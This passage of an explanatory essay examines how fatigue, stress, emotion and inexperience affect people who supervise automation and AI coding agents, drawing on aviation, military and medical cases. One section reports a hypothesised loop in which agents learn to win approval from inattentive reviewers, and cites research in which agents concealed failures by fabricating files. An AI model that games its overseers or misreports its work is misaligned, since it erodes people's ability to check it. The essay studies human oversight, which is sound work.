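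Andersson and colleagues also report that their data are at least 22 times more likely if fatigue has no effect than if it has the predicted one. This figure overstates the evidence, because their analysis assumed that effects of many levels were plausible on a scale with only five. If we instead expect effects of around 0.2 of a level, the result for urgency in the afternoon overlap is about twice as likely if decision fatigue exists as if it has no effect, which is hardly evidence either way. The intervals are more informative, and they rule out a large effect in this setting.

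A weaker method could easily have found an effect in the same data. The share of calls rated most urgent rose from 14.8% at around 8 a.m. to 21.1% at around midnight, probably because different people call at night. An earlier study, *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019), looked for a shift towards cautious decisions in about 4,000 calls to a Scottish helpline. Researchers have often described such shifts as decision fatigue. The study followed nurses as the time since their last break increased, but it lacked the comparison between work shifts that makes the Swedish result convincing.

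Nobody in the Swedish study checked whether the nurses' ratings were correct, so it does not show that tired nurses judged as well as fresh ones. The nurses were also talking to patients and had software to guide them, so their attention had less opportunity to drift than that of a person watching a screen might. An operator's attention may still fade during a long watch, even if making decisions does not deplete her.

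### Approving an agent's commands

Hospitals had trouble with repeated prompts before AI agents existed. Clinical software warns doctors about drug interactions or overdue tests, and they learn to dismiss the warnings, a habit known as alert fatigue. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians accepted fewer reminders as they received more of them, particularly when the reminders were repeats. Approval fatigue leads people to agree to requests rather than dismiss them, but in both cases they do whatever clears the message fastest.

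Some of the first figures on approvals come from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. With manual approval, it asks the user before running commands or modifying files. Users accept 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

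A high approval rate does not by itself show whether a reviewer is paying attention. Suppose 10 commands in 10,000 are dangerous. One reviewer catches nine of them and also turns down 3% of the harmless commands, perhaps because she has changed her mind about what she wants. She approves 96.9% of all commands. Another reviewer turns down 3% of commands at random, so he approves 97% and will probably miss all 10 dangerous ones. Their approval rates differ by about a tenth of a percentage point, so only a test with known errors can tell them apart. Likewise, a rise in the approval rate over time could mean that users have become careless or that the agent has improved.

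Other figures from Anthropic at least suggest that users dislike the prompts. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Yet users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval. They evidently do object to some requests, although a plan invites changes more than a single command does.

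The company also ran a test with known errors, hiring 1,053 testers through a research firm. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but the company didn't tell them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

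The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but the experiment does not isolate fatigue as the cause. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. If the dangerous command did not appear at a random point, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so we cannot tell whether the later group had become worse at recognising danger or less willing to object. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was announcing that the classifier would replace manual approval as the default.

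Most testers missed the command even early in a session. If all of them had done as well as the early group, the share who missed it would have fallen only from about 86% to 83%, so fatigue within the session explains little of the overall failure. Some testers may not have understood the command, and others may have arrived with a habit of clicking through prompts or seen no reason to care, and breaks would do little to fix any of these problems.

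### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer," meaning that overseeing agents damages the abilities it requires. The claim goes beyond approval fatigue. The user of an agent has her own task to finish while she judges each step, keeps track of the plan and anticipates side effects. The agent produces text faster than she can read it, so she relies on shortcuts. In time, they argue, she loses track of what the agent is doing and then loses some of the skill she would need to correct it.

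Mitchell and colleagues have stronger evidence for the shortcuts than for the loss of attention over many approvals. Their evidence for the shortcuts is direct and comes from a study of experienced developers who supervised coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. The evidence for the loss of attention is mainly users' own accounts and descriptions of approval fatigue. Anthropic's experiment adds a measurement, but it has the weaknesses described above.

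The evidence cited for lasting damage comes from research on older forms of automation and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI system. Neither shows that a programmer who has approved commands for a year is worse at spotting a dangerous one than she was at the start. Researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly over months to find out.

The most speculative step concerns training. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how often users disapprove of their actions. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an inattentive user's approval is weak evidence that an action was right. If developers treat it as a sign of success, training may favour agents that are easy to approve because they give confident summaries and simplified plans that people can skim. Users would then scrutinise the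 agents' actions even less, making later approvals less reliable evidence.

A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a developer rewards an agent only for approvals, and users reject 17% of dangerous commands and 3% of safe ones. The 3% is an assumption based on the overall rejection rate. Users then approve safe commands 14 percentage points more often than dangerous ones. If they reject only 5% of dangerous commands, as in the later part of Anthropic's sessions, the gap shrinks to two points. The agent would then gain more from a more confident summary that raised approvals by three points than from avoiding the dangerous command.

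Mitchell and colleagues call this loop "potential" and report no experiment that demonstrates it. They argue by analogy with sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree too readily, which users prefer even when it serves them badly. They also cite research in which agents concealed failures, for instance by fabricating files, though it does not show that the agents learned to do this from tired reviewers. They warn that an agent might learn which problems its overseer tends to miss. Among other things, they propose tracking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue, which would help to test the idea.

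Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people may adapt to agents as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions while a plan is already running. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The two tasks do differ, but that does not show that practice won't help. Users have already adapted in one sense, by writing rules to avoid the approval prompts, though that hardly improves oversight.

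Better explanations and records of what the agent did could partly solve the problem, and one proposed tool groups related actions so that the user can review them together. But a tired user may not read an explanation, and a wrong one can mislead her. A better screen also can't make up for a session that is too long, so another proposal is for employers to provide breaks and rotate people between tasks.

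Mitchell and colleagues dispute the expectation that agents will become so well aligned with human wishes that nobody will need to watch them. They argue that no one has demonstrated such alignment and that current regulations require oversight in any case. They also doubt that training on users' preferences could produce it, since inattentive users would be supplying the preferences. This last argument depends on an unproven loop in which careless approvals shape later training, but developers could guard against it now by checking approvals against a separate measure of how carefully people reviewed.

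## How startle, stress and anger change decisions

Boredom and fatigue build up over hours, but an alarm can change an operator's condition in less than a second. Startle lasts for seconds, acute stress for minutes to an hour or so, and a bad mood sometimes for days. These states are temporary, so waiting for them to pass is a simple rule that an angry operator can often follow. A startled operator usually can't, because she has to deal with the event that startled her. In several well-documented accidents, the emotion seems to have done less harm than a mistaken idea of what was happening, which does not fade with time as emotion does.

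### Startle and surprise

People often use "startle" and "surprise" interchangeably. In *Managing startle and surprise in the cockpit*, Landman (2019) distinguishes them with a model she first published with four colleagues in 2017.

Startle is a quick defensive reaction to something sudden and possibly dangerous, such as a loud bang. A startled person blinks, raises the shoulders and bends the elbows, typically within a tenth of a second (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026, *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*). These movements are a problem for someone holding the controls of an aircraft. If the threat persists, the heart speeds up and the body releases the stress hormone cortisol.

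Surprise comes from a mismatch between what people observe and what they expected. In Landman's model, pilots interpret what they see using a frame, which is knowledge from past experience about what kind of situation they are in, what should happen next and what to do. They keep comparing events with the frame but may not notice a small mismatch, especially if the frame makes it seem unlikely. A larger mismatch surprises them, and they have to explain it. They may decide that they misread an instrument, add detail to the frame, or replace the frame.

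Replacing a frame, which she calls reframing, takes deliberate effort, and people tend to avoid it. Pilots who have lost one frame and not yet found another cannot tell which readings matter, so they may react to each in turn without a plan. Stress makes this worse because it reduces the mental capacity that reframing requires.

Startle and surprise can occur separately. A lightning strike during a forecast thunderstorm startles pilots but is easy for them to explain, while a screen that quietly goes blank may surprise them without startling them.

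A wrong expectation can cause errors even in people who are not startled. In two experiments, one in a simulator and one in a real aircraft, Landman misled non-pilots about which way the aircraft was tilted. She then asked them to level it using the artificial horizon, the instrument that shows the tilt. Some steered the wrong way, although the instrument in front of them was correct. She thinks they did so too quickly to have been overwhelmed by startle.

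She also tested 20 airline pilots on recovering from an aerodynamic stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. Each pilot faced one expected stall and one unexpected one. They had practised the recovery just beforehand, yet the proportion who followed the procedure was about 25% lower in the unexpected stall. The pilots also reported both more startle and more surprise in that stall, so the experiment can't show which of the two made them less likely to follow the procedure.

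The pilots made one of their errors even when they knew the stall was coming. The procedure requires them to reduce the angle of the wings to the air before they level the aircraft, but all 20 levelled it without waiting. Landman takes this to show how hard it is to suppress an intuitive response when startled and surprised. Since it also happened without surprise, it could equally be an ordinary habit.

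Chen and colleagues tried to measure startle and surprise separately. Twenty-six professional pilots each flew eight short flights in a moving simulator of a light twin-engined aircraft. Some flights were uneventful. In others an engine failed, lightning struck, a display went dark or heavy cargo broke loose. During each flight the pilots heard a digit every two and a half seconds and pressed a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. Slower answers suggested that a pilot had less mental capacity to spare. After each flight the pilots rated how startled and how surprised they had been, from 1 to 5.

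Pilots answered 49 milliseconds more slowly for each extra point on the startle scale, while surprise had no significant effect. Neither rating predicted how many answers were correct. The effect of startle was modest. Going from the lowest startle rating to the highest would add about 0.2 seconds, while the engine failure added 0.26 seconds compared with a normal take-off, after allowing for startle and surprise. The failure also lowered the pilots' accuracy by about 25 percentage points. Controlling the damaged aircraft seems to have taken up more of their attention than being startled did.

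These results do not show that surprise is harmless. The analysis compared pilots' reactions to the same event, so it provides little evidence about whether more surprising events do more harm. Across the eight flights, pilots answered more slowly when events were more surprising, but those events were also more startling. None of the events presented a problem that took long to solve, and the digit task measured spare capacity rather than the quality of the pilots' decisions about the aircraft.

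The slowing passed quickly after the lightning strike and the display failure, but when pilots had to fight the controls, it lasted for all 28 seconds of the test. In older laboratory studies, startled people took 17 to 60 seconds to recover their ability to process information. An operator can often take that long, provided she then looks for the right explanation.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust control switched off, and the pilots had to fly by hand without reliable speed readings. Bainbridge described this kind of handover, in which the operator must take over when the task is hardest. The aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic about four minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

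The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French accident investigation agency, attributes the pilot's excessive control movements at the beginning of the accident to "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection" (quoted by Flightglobal). The report adds that the crew's lack of training in the delicate handling required at high altitude made the problem worse. According to the magazine Flying, the investigators thought that the crew then acted in a less and less structured way until they lost all understanding of the situation.

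Startle is a weaker explanation for what followed. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the pilots never mentioned it. Landman suggests that they had wrongly concluded that the aircraft was flying too fast. Pilots knew the dangers of overspeed well but had little training in high-altitude stalls, so overspeed would have come to mind more easily. It would also have given them a reason to raise the nose, which makes a stall worse. Stress could then have made that belief harder to give up.

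The sequence is plausible, but no one measured the pilots' state. The investigators inferred startle from the control movements, and a calm but untrained pilot might have made some of the same ones. Other people's decisions also mattered. AVweb reports that Airbus and Air France already knew the speed probes were deficient and had begun modifying aircraft two days before the crash, after the European regulator decided not to make the change compulsory.

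A crew can fix on a wrong explanation without being startled. Landman gives the example of West Caribbean Airways flight 708, which crashed in 2005 after its engines lost power at high altitude and it stalled. At first the crew seemed to underestimate the danger, since they asked air traffic control for a lower altitude without declaring an emergency. The captain then thought the problem was an engine failure and pulled the nose up. He disregarded the stall warnings and his first officer, who told him twice that they were stalling. Calming the captain would probably not have helped much, because he needed a different explanation of what the aircraft was doing.

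### Stress over the following hour

Acute stress sets in when people feel a situation demands more than they can manage and threatens their well-being. It often follows startle or surprise but lasts longer. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) combined 51 studies with 2,486 participants to estimate how stress affects the abilities people need for planning and self-control. The effects below are in standard deviations, and a minus sign means stressed people did worse than unstressed ones.

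| Ability | Average effect of stress | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping information in mind and updating it (working memory) | −0.20 | −0.33 to −0.06 |
| Switching to a new rule (cognitive flexibility) | −0.30 | −0.58 to −0.02 |
| Ignoring irrelevant information (cognitive inhibition) | −0.21 | −0.38 to −0.04 |
| Holding back an action (response inhibition) | +0.30 | +0.02 to +0.57 |

These effects are small. If scores follow a normal curve, the average stressed person has a worse working memory than about 58% of unstressed people, where 50% would mean no effect. The effect was larger when a task placed a heavy load on working memory (−0.30) than when it did not (−0.05). A controller watching one gauge may be almost unaffected, while a colleague who has to remember several readings and the next steps of a repair does noticeably worse. More severe stress also impaired working memory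 more.

The result for cognitive flexibility is the most relevant to a wrong diagnosis, since reframing means giving up one rule for another. It is also among the least certain, because it rests on six studies with 280 participants. Most of the tests were simple tasks, such as sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. The results therefore give some support to the mechanism that Landman proposes for pilots, but they come from laboratory volunteers who were not flying.

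Stressed people were better at holding back an action. Sleep loss had the opposite effect in the experiment described earlier, where people kept responding when they should have held back. Tired and frightened operators may both misjudge a fault, but a safeguard against hasty action, such as a second confirmation, might help tired operators more.

Shields and colleagues found that the longer the delay between the start of stress and a test, the worse people's working memory became. In studies where researchers gave people cortisol as a drug, it impaired working memory at first but improved it after slightly more than an hour. The difference suggests that cortisol alone does not explain the harm from stress, which may not fade as the hormone clears. The evidence for the stress trend is only just significant and comes from different studies with different delays. It is still a reason to doubt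 that an operator has recovered as soon as she feels calmer, but it does not show how long she should wait.

Weaker working memory does not necessarily lead to worse decisions, because people can compensate by concentrating harder. Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand studied decisions directly in *Effects of Stress on Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2016), a meta-analysis of 32 data sets with 1,829 participants. Stressed people took more risks and pursued rewards more, but the overall effect was only 0.17 standard deviations. The effect was 0.26 standard deviations in tasks where taking risks was a bad strategy and close to zero in other tasks.

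Even the effect of stress on reward seeking seems to depend on the task. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, a meta-analysis of 11 studies, found no consistent tendency for stressed people to prefer a smaller sum now to a larger one later. Timing may also matter. Pabst and colleagues (2013) found that people avoided risks 5 and 18 minutes after the stress began but took more risks after 28 minutes, when their cortisol peaked. If that holds for operators, the same person might be too cautious at the start of an incident and too bold half an hour later.

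Stress also changes what people attend to and how they decide. According to Landman, their attention shifts from what their goals require to whatever stands out, such as the loudest alarm. They also prefer familiar and simple solutions, and may follow a procedure or a superior despite signs that doing so is wrong. *Urban noise-induced stress and decision-making* suggests a possible cause, which is that stress weakens the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning, so behaviour depends more on brain regions involved in habit. Relying on habit is useful in an emergency that the operator has practised, but harmful in one that only looks similar.

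*How does stress affect decision making?* (Open Forum, 2026) describes an experiment suggesting that time pressure brings out effects that stress alone does not. Forty-two people gave a speech to two unsmiling "experts" in lab coats and then did mental arithmetic aloud, starting again after every mistake. On a different day, they completed a session without observers or penalties. In both sessions, they had to decide whether any combination of items would reach a minimum value without exceeding a backpack's weight limit.

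Stress alone had little or no effect on people's answers. But they ran out of time on about a third of the decisions, and on those, stress lowered accuracy by an average of five percentage points. When a workable combination existed, accuracy on these hurried decisions fell from 83% to 57%, because people became much readier to answer that there was none. If half of the hurried problems had a solution, accuracy on the unsolvable ones must have risen by about 16 points. Stress would then have mainly shifted people's response criterion, with little loss of their ability to tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones.

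The researchers had not planned to compare hurried decisions with the rest, and stress may have affected which problems people ran out of time on. They are trying to replicate the result. If it holds up, an operator who has a minute to decide whether there is any safe way to keep a plant running may conclude too quickly that there is none. That mistake could be expensive, though it would often be safe.

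### Misreading a correct display on the USS Vincennes

People can expect something so strongly that they disregard a machine that is working properly. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when an Iranian airliner took off and flew towards it. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

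The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared what the crew had said with what the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded. The recordings showed that the aircraft had climbed steadily, but in the final minutes crew members had reported that it was descending towards them and gaining speed. The inquiry traced the mistake to an early report that the aircraft was transmitting a military identification code. It concluded that the officer who relayed information about the aircraft had then unconsciously distorted the data to fit his expectations, and called this "scenario fulfillment".

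This is almost the reverse of automation bias. The crew would have done better to trust the machine, but they had already decided what it would show. Their expectation was understandable, because an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship, USS Stark, with two missiles the year before and killed 37 sailors. When missing an attack could kill that many people, it makes sense to require less evidence before firing. But requiring less evidence can't explain why someone would report a climbing aircraft as descending. The crew's evidence had become wrong, and changing how much of it they required would not have corrected it.

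The inquiry thought stress might have played a major part. The captain had less than four minutes to decide after he learned of the possible threat, and he was fighting the gunboats at the same time. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, later wrote that he had judged the same aircraft to be harmless. His ship was not in the gunfight, so he was probably under less stress, but he also had less reason to expect an attack, and we can't tell from the comparison which made the difference. Both crews were trained operators, so such distortions don't happen only to students in a laboratory.

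### Anger, fear and mood

Startle and stress come from the emergency itself, but an operator can also bring an emotion to work from an argument at home. In *Fear, Anger, and Risk* (2001), Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner argued that each emotion comes with a way of appraising events. Frightened people tend to see events as uncertain and outside their control, while angry people feel certain and in control. People carry these appraisals over to unrelated matters, so fear should make them perceive more risk and anger less.

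Their studies of students supported this. Fearful students were more pessimistic about their futures and preferred safe options, while angry students were more optimistic and more willing to take risks. Most of the studies measured how fearful or angry the students generally were, rather than how they felt at the time. In the last study, Lerner and Keltner instead produced the emotions by asking students to write about things that frightened or angered them, and the students' estimates of risk differed in the same direction.

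On this account, whether an unpleasant emotion makes an operator suspicious depends on which emotion it is. A frightened programmer might refuse harmless requests from an AI agent, while an angry one might approve a dangerous command because she feels sure that nothing will go wrong. These predictions are based on students' views of their own lives and need to be tested on people who supervise machines.

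Lerner and Keltner would expect a frightened operator to be cautious, but frightening situations are usually stressful too, and Starcke and Brand found that stressed people took slightly more risks. The findings are compatible, since laboratory stress can involve embarrassment or frustration as well as fear, and the tasks were different. But we can't say with confidence whether a frightened operator will be too cautious or take too many risks.

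In *Affective Processes in Human–Automation Interactions* (2011), Stephanie Merritt showed participants video clips chosen to put them in a good or a bad mood, then had them search X-ray images with the help of a fictitious automated system. She measured how much they trusted the system, liked it and relied on it at five points during the task. Happier participants liked and trusted the system more throughout.

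Early in the task, participants' liking for the system was the only thing Merritt measured that predicted how much they relied on it. Trust began to predict reliance later. Participants' beliefs about the system's accuracy had no significant direct effect at any point. So mood may matter most when an operator starts to use an unfamiliar system and has little evidence about it. Relying on the system more is not necessarily a mistake. A cheerful operator who follows a good system will make fewer errors than a gloomy one who ignores it, and cheerfulness becomes a problem only when the system is poor. Merritt's participants were not trained security screeners, who would know what the machine usually gets wrong and might be less influenced by mood.

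### When feeling helps

Removing emotion altogether would not necessarily improve an operator's judgment. Stress appears to help people hold back an action, and Shields and colleagues note that it can also help them form new memories. Its effects also vary from person to person. *Trait Anxiety Leads to "Better" Performance?* reports an experiment in which stress made people neglect long-term rewards and adjust less well to risk. Yet participants who were anxious by temperament tended to decide better under stress when they did not know the odds. An anxious temperament may therefore be useful in an emergency, though a correlation in one experiment is a poor basis for hiring anxious people.

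Feelings may also carry information. *Urban noise-induced stress and decision-making* summarises a theory that people rely on bodily and emotional signals to make good decisions under uncertainty. An experienced operator may feel uneasy about a set of readings before she can say what is wrong with them. But unease about a real fault may feel the same as unease left over from a bad morning.

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983 when the satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches. In 1999 Petrov told the *Washington Post* about "a funny feeling in my gut".

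He also thought that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, did not fully trust the new system, and knew that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Because he had these reasons, we can't tell whether the feeling led to his decision or merely accompanied it. He described the feeling years later, when he knew that no missiles had been coming, and people easily remember having been surer than they were.

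Petrov's case shows that a trained operator under extreme stress can overrule a machine and be right. We cannot tell from it how reliable feelings like his are, because we do not know how many other operators have had one and been wrong. We also cannot tell from one correct decision whether he was good at recognising false alarms or reluctant to report an attack.

His knowledge of the system is probably the better explanation. An officer new to the post might have felt just as uneasy, but would have had less reason to suspect a satellite error rather than an American attack.

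## What inexperienced operators miss

Operators usually gain knowledge like Petrov's through experience. They learn to recognise situations, understand roughly how the machine fails, and have some sense of when a problem is beyond their ability. Time in the job does not guarantee any of this, particularly when the machine seldom fails.

### How experts recognise a situation

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied how fire commanders decide what to do when they have no time to compare options. The commanders usually considered only one option, not the two the researchers had expected. According to *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), the commander recognises the fire as a familiar kind, and a plausible action comes to mind. He imagines carrying it out and adjusts the plan if he foresees a problem. If he can't fix the problem, he turns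 to the next most plausible action. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision making.

The method depends on a large store of patterns. By one estimate, chess masters recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about a decade of serious play to learn. Experts often can't say what they have recognised. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests showed it, but at first couldn't explain how. Researchers identified the signs the nurses were using by asking them about particular cases. Some signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of those in adults, so a nurse who knew only adult patients could have misread them. The researchers then used the signs to teach new nurses.

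A new plant controller is at a disadvantage in both steps. She may not recognise a falling coolant reading as the kind that a faulty gauge produces. If she considers shutting down the pump, she has to predict how the rest of the plant will respond, and her understanding of the plant may be wrong. Experts can also go wrong in the first step, as the West Caribbean captain did when he mistook a stall for a more familiar emergency, an engine failure.

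### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, while Klein studied experts whose intuition worked. They expected to disagree, but concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to provide reliable cues, and enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise develops only under particular conditions.

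A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses, so a fire commander can learn the signs. Investors have much less to learn from in share prices, because any public information that predicted a price would already have affected it. In some environments, people learn the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein give the example of an early 20th-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, which infected them, so the plentiful feedback he received confirmed his hunches.

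Confidence doesn't show whether the conditions hold. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, even though the results showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. People tend to feel confident when their information is consistent, so several weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another can make them overconfident.

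Expertise is also uneven. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices but poor at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein consider being able to recognise an unfamiliar situation part of genuine expertise. Much of the job is unfamiliar to a beginner, so feeling that something is strange doesn't much help her judge whether it is wrong.

### Years of watching a machine that rarely fails

These conditions suggest that an operator could supervise a reliable machine for years and learn little about its failures. If a serious fault occurs at random, on average once in 10,000 hours, and she works 1,600 hours a year, there is a 45% chance that she will not have seen one after five years. If she has seen any, there were probably only one or two, and the next may be different.

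An operator who has spent years watching a system run normally will know what that looks like, which should help her notice when something changes. But she may still be close to a beginner at working out the cause and choosing a response, because both require knowledge of faults. Simulators can expose her to some of the faults she hasn't encountered.

People who approve an AI agent's actions make many decisions but get poor feedback on them. If a programmer refuses a command, she usually doesn't learn whether it would have done harm. If she approves one that exposes a password, she may not find out either, because the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces, as Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. She will then count the bad approval as a success, and can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

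### Who follows wrong advice

Medical experiments can directly compare novices and experts who receive the same bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a well-known 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
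|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped the radiologists assess mammograms considerably better when the advice was wrong, but made little difference when it was right. Even the most experienced group, which had only five members, made more errors than correct assessments when the advice was wrong. These figures compare good advice with bad, so they do not show how many of the same mammograms the radiologists would have misread without any advice.

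An employer could easily overlook this difference until the machine starts to fail, because beginners using a reliable machine may look almost as good as experts. If the machine were right 95% of the time and people behaved as they did in the experiment, the inexperienced group would be correct in about 77% of cases and the very experienced group in about 80%. If the machine were right only half the time, the figures would be 50% and 64%.

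A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, compared how nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Without AI, the least and most experienced groups gave the same number of unremarkable ratings on these scans, so a test of unaided skill would have missed the difference between them. But each group seems to have had only three readers, so one unusually trusting person could have changed the result.

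Those experiments tested simple suggestions about images. A language model can also give a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis, and Sánchez reports a trial in which a model's erroneous advice misled physicians who had all been trained in AI literacy. Without an untrained group for comparison, the trial can't show whether the training helped.

Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and this is a single trial, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. They still show why resistance to a machine is a poor measure of expertise, since a doctor who ignored all its advice would avoid the wrong suggestions but gain nothing from the right ones. Neither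 result shows whether senior physicians used the advice better than junior ones.

### How experienced users supervise coding agents

Experience made radiologists less dependent on the machine, but people who use coding agents tend to give them more freedom over time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between one user instruction and the next.

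Anthropic interprets the difference between new and experienced users as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary, perhaps because they have learned when it needs help. On this reading, their trust has become better calibrated. The Decoder was more sceptical and emphasised that experienced users give the agent much more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

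The higher interruption rate need not mean that experienced users are more watchful. Suppose people interrupt only when they have turned approvals off, and do so equally often whatever their experience. Doubling the share of sessions with approvals off from 20% to 40% would then raise interruptions from 5% to 10% of turns, close to the 9% that Anthropic observed. The assumption is extreme, since people can interrupt in either mode, but it shows that the increase is weak evidence of greater watchfulness. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with danger. In 17% of interruptions, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

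People who keep using an agent for 750 sessions may have trusted it more from the start. That probably doesn't explain the whole trend, because *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) describes developers at one company who began by approving every edit and command, then switched to autonomous mode as they became more confident. Their switch doesn't show that this confidence was justified.

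The survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues gives some support to the other interpretation, growing complacency. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they did not compensate by using more safeguards. Developers who reviewed code carefully were not reliably careful when approving actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, and the difference could be chance.

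Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. About 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Heavy users might hear of more problems and also approve more actions, so Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, and the gap remained. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study, one person did become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. Another often approved requests without much thought when in a rush, which more experience would not necessarily prevent.

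Developers treat some risks as more serious than others, at least to some extent. In the survey, 21% often let an agent read secrets or other sensitive files without close review, while 36% often let it access the internet and connected tools without close review. Skipping checks on harmless actions may be sensible, but the survey relied on self-reports, and nobody checked whether the approved actions were safe. Testing new and experienced users with known errors would help show whether they are skipping unnecessary checks or missing real risks.

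### Knowing the work and knowing the agent

Long experience with an agent is different from knowledge of the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured task knowledge in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude rated each user's expertise at the task and judged whether the session succeeded. A success counted as verified only if there was also firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher.

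Experts also recovered more often when something went wrong, reaching verified success in 15% of troubled sessions, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. A background in software mattered less. An accountant who knows exactly what a program must calculate can count as an expert, even if she has never written a program.

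These comparisons adjust for the type and estimated value of the task, but the expertise ratings may partly reflect how well the session went. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, so a user could look less expert because the session went badly. A session could also count as successful if the user got the intended result, even if they approved something unsafe along the way.

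Experienced programmers take shortcuts too. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 13 of whom had programmed for at least seven years. The developers skimmed an agent's summaries and explanations for signs of trouble. They also used the two shortcuts described earlier, trusting the agent's plan and its passing tests. But an agent can depart from its plan, and tests find only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

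The developers tended to trust agents most where they knew least. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and they "looked legit". Years of programming had given him the habit of reviewing code, but he did not know Go well enough to review it effectively, which fits Kahneman and Klein's point about patchy expertise. Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed. This comparison is useful if the agents make different mistakes, but it adds little if they share a weakness.

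Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that these shortcuts are necessary because nobody can follow everything an agent does. Some shortcuts probably are unavoidable, but the study did not measure how many errors each one let through. Most of the developers also worked at the same company as the researchers, and they delegated fairly small tasks, for which a quick check may be enough.

### The Patriot crews of 2003

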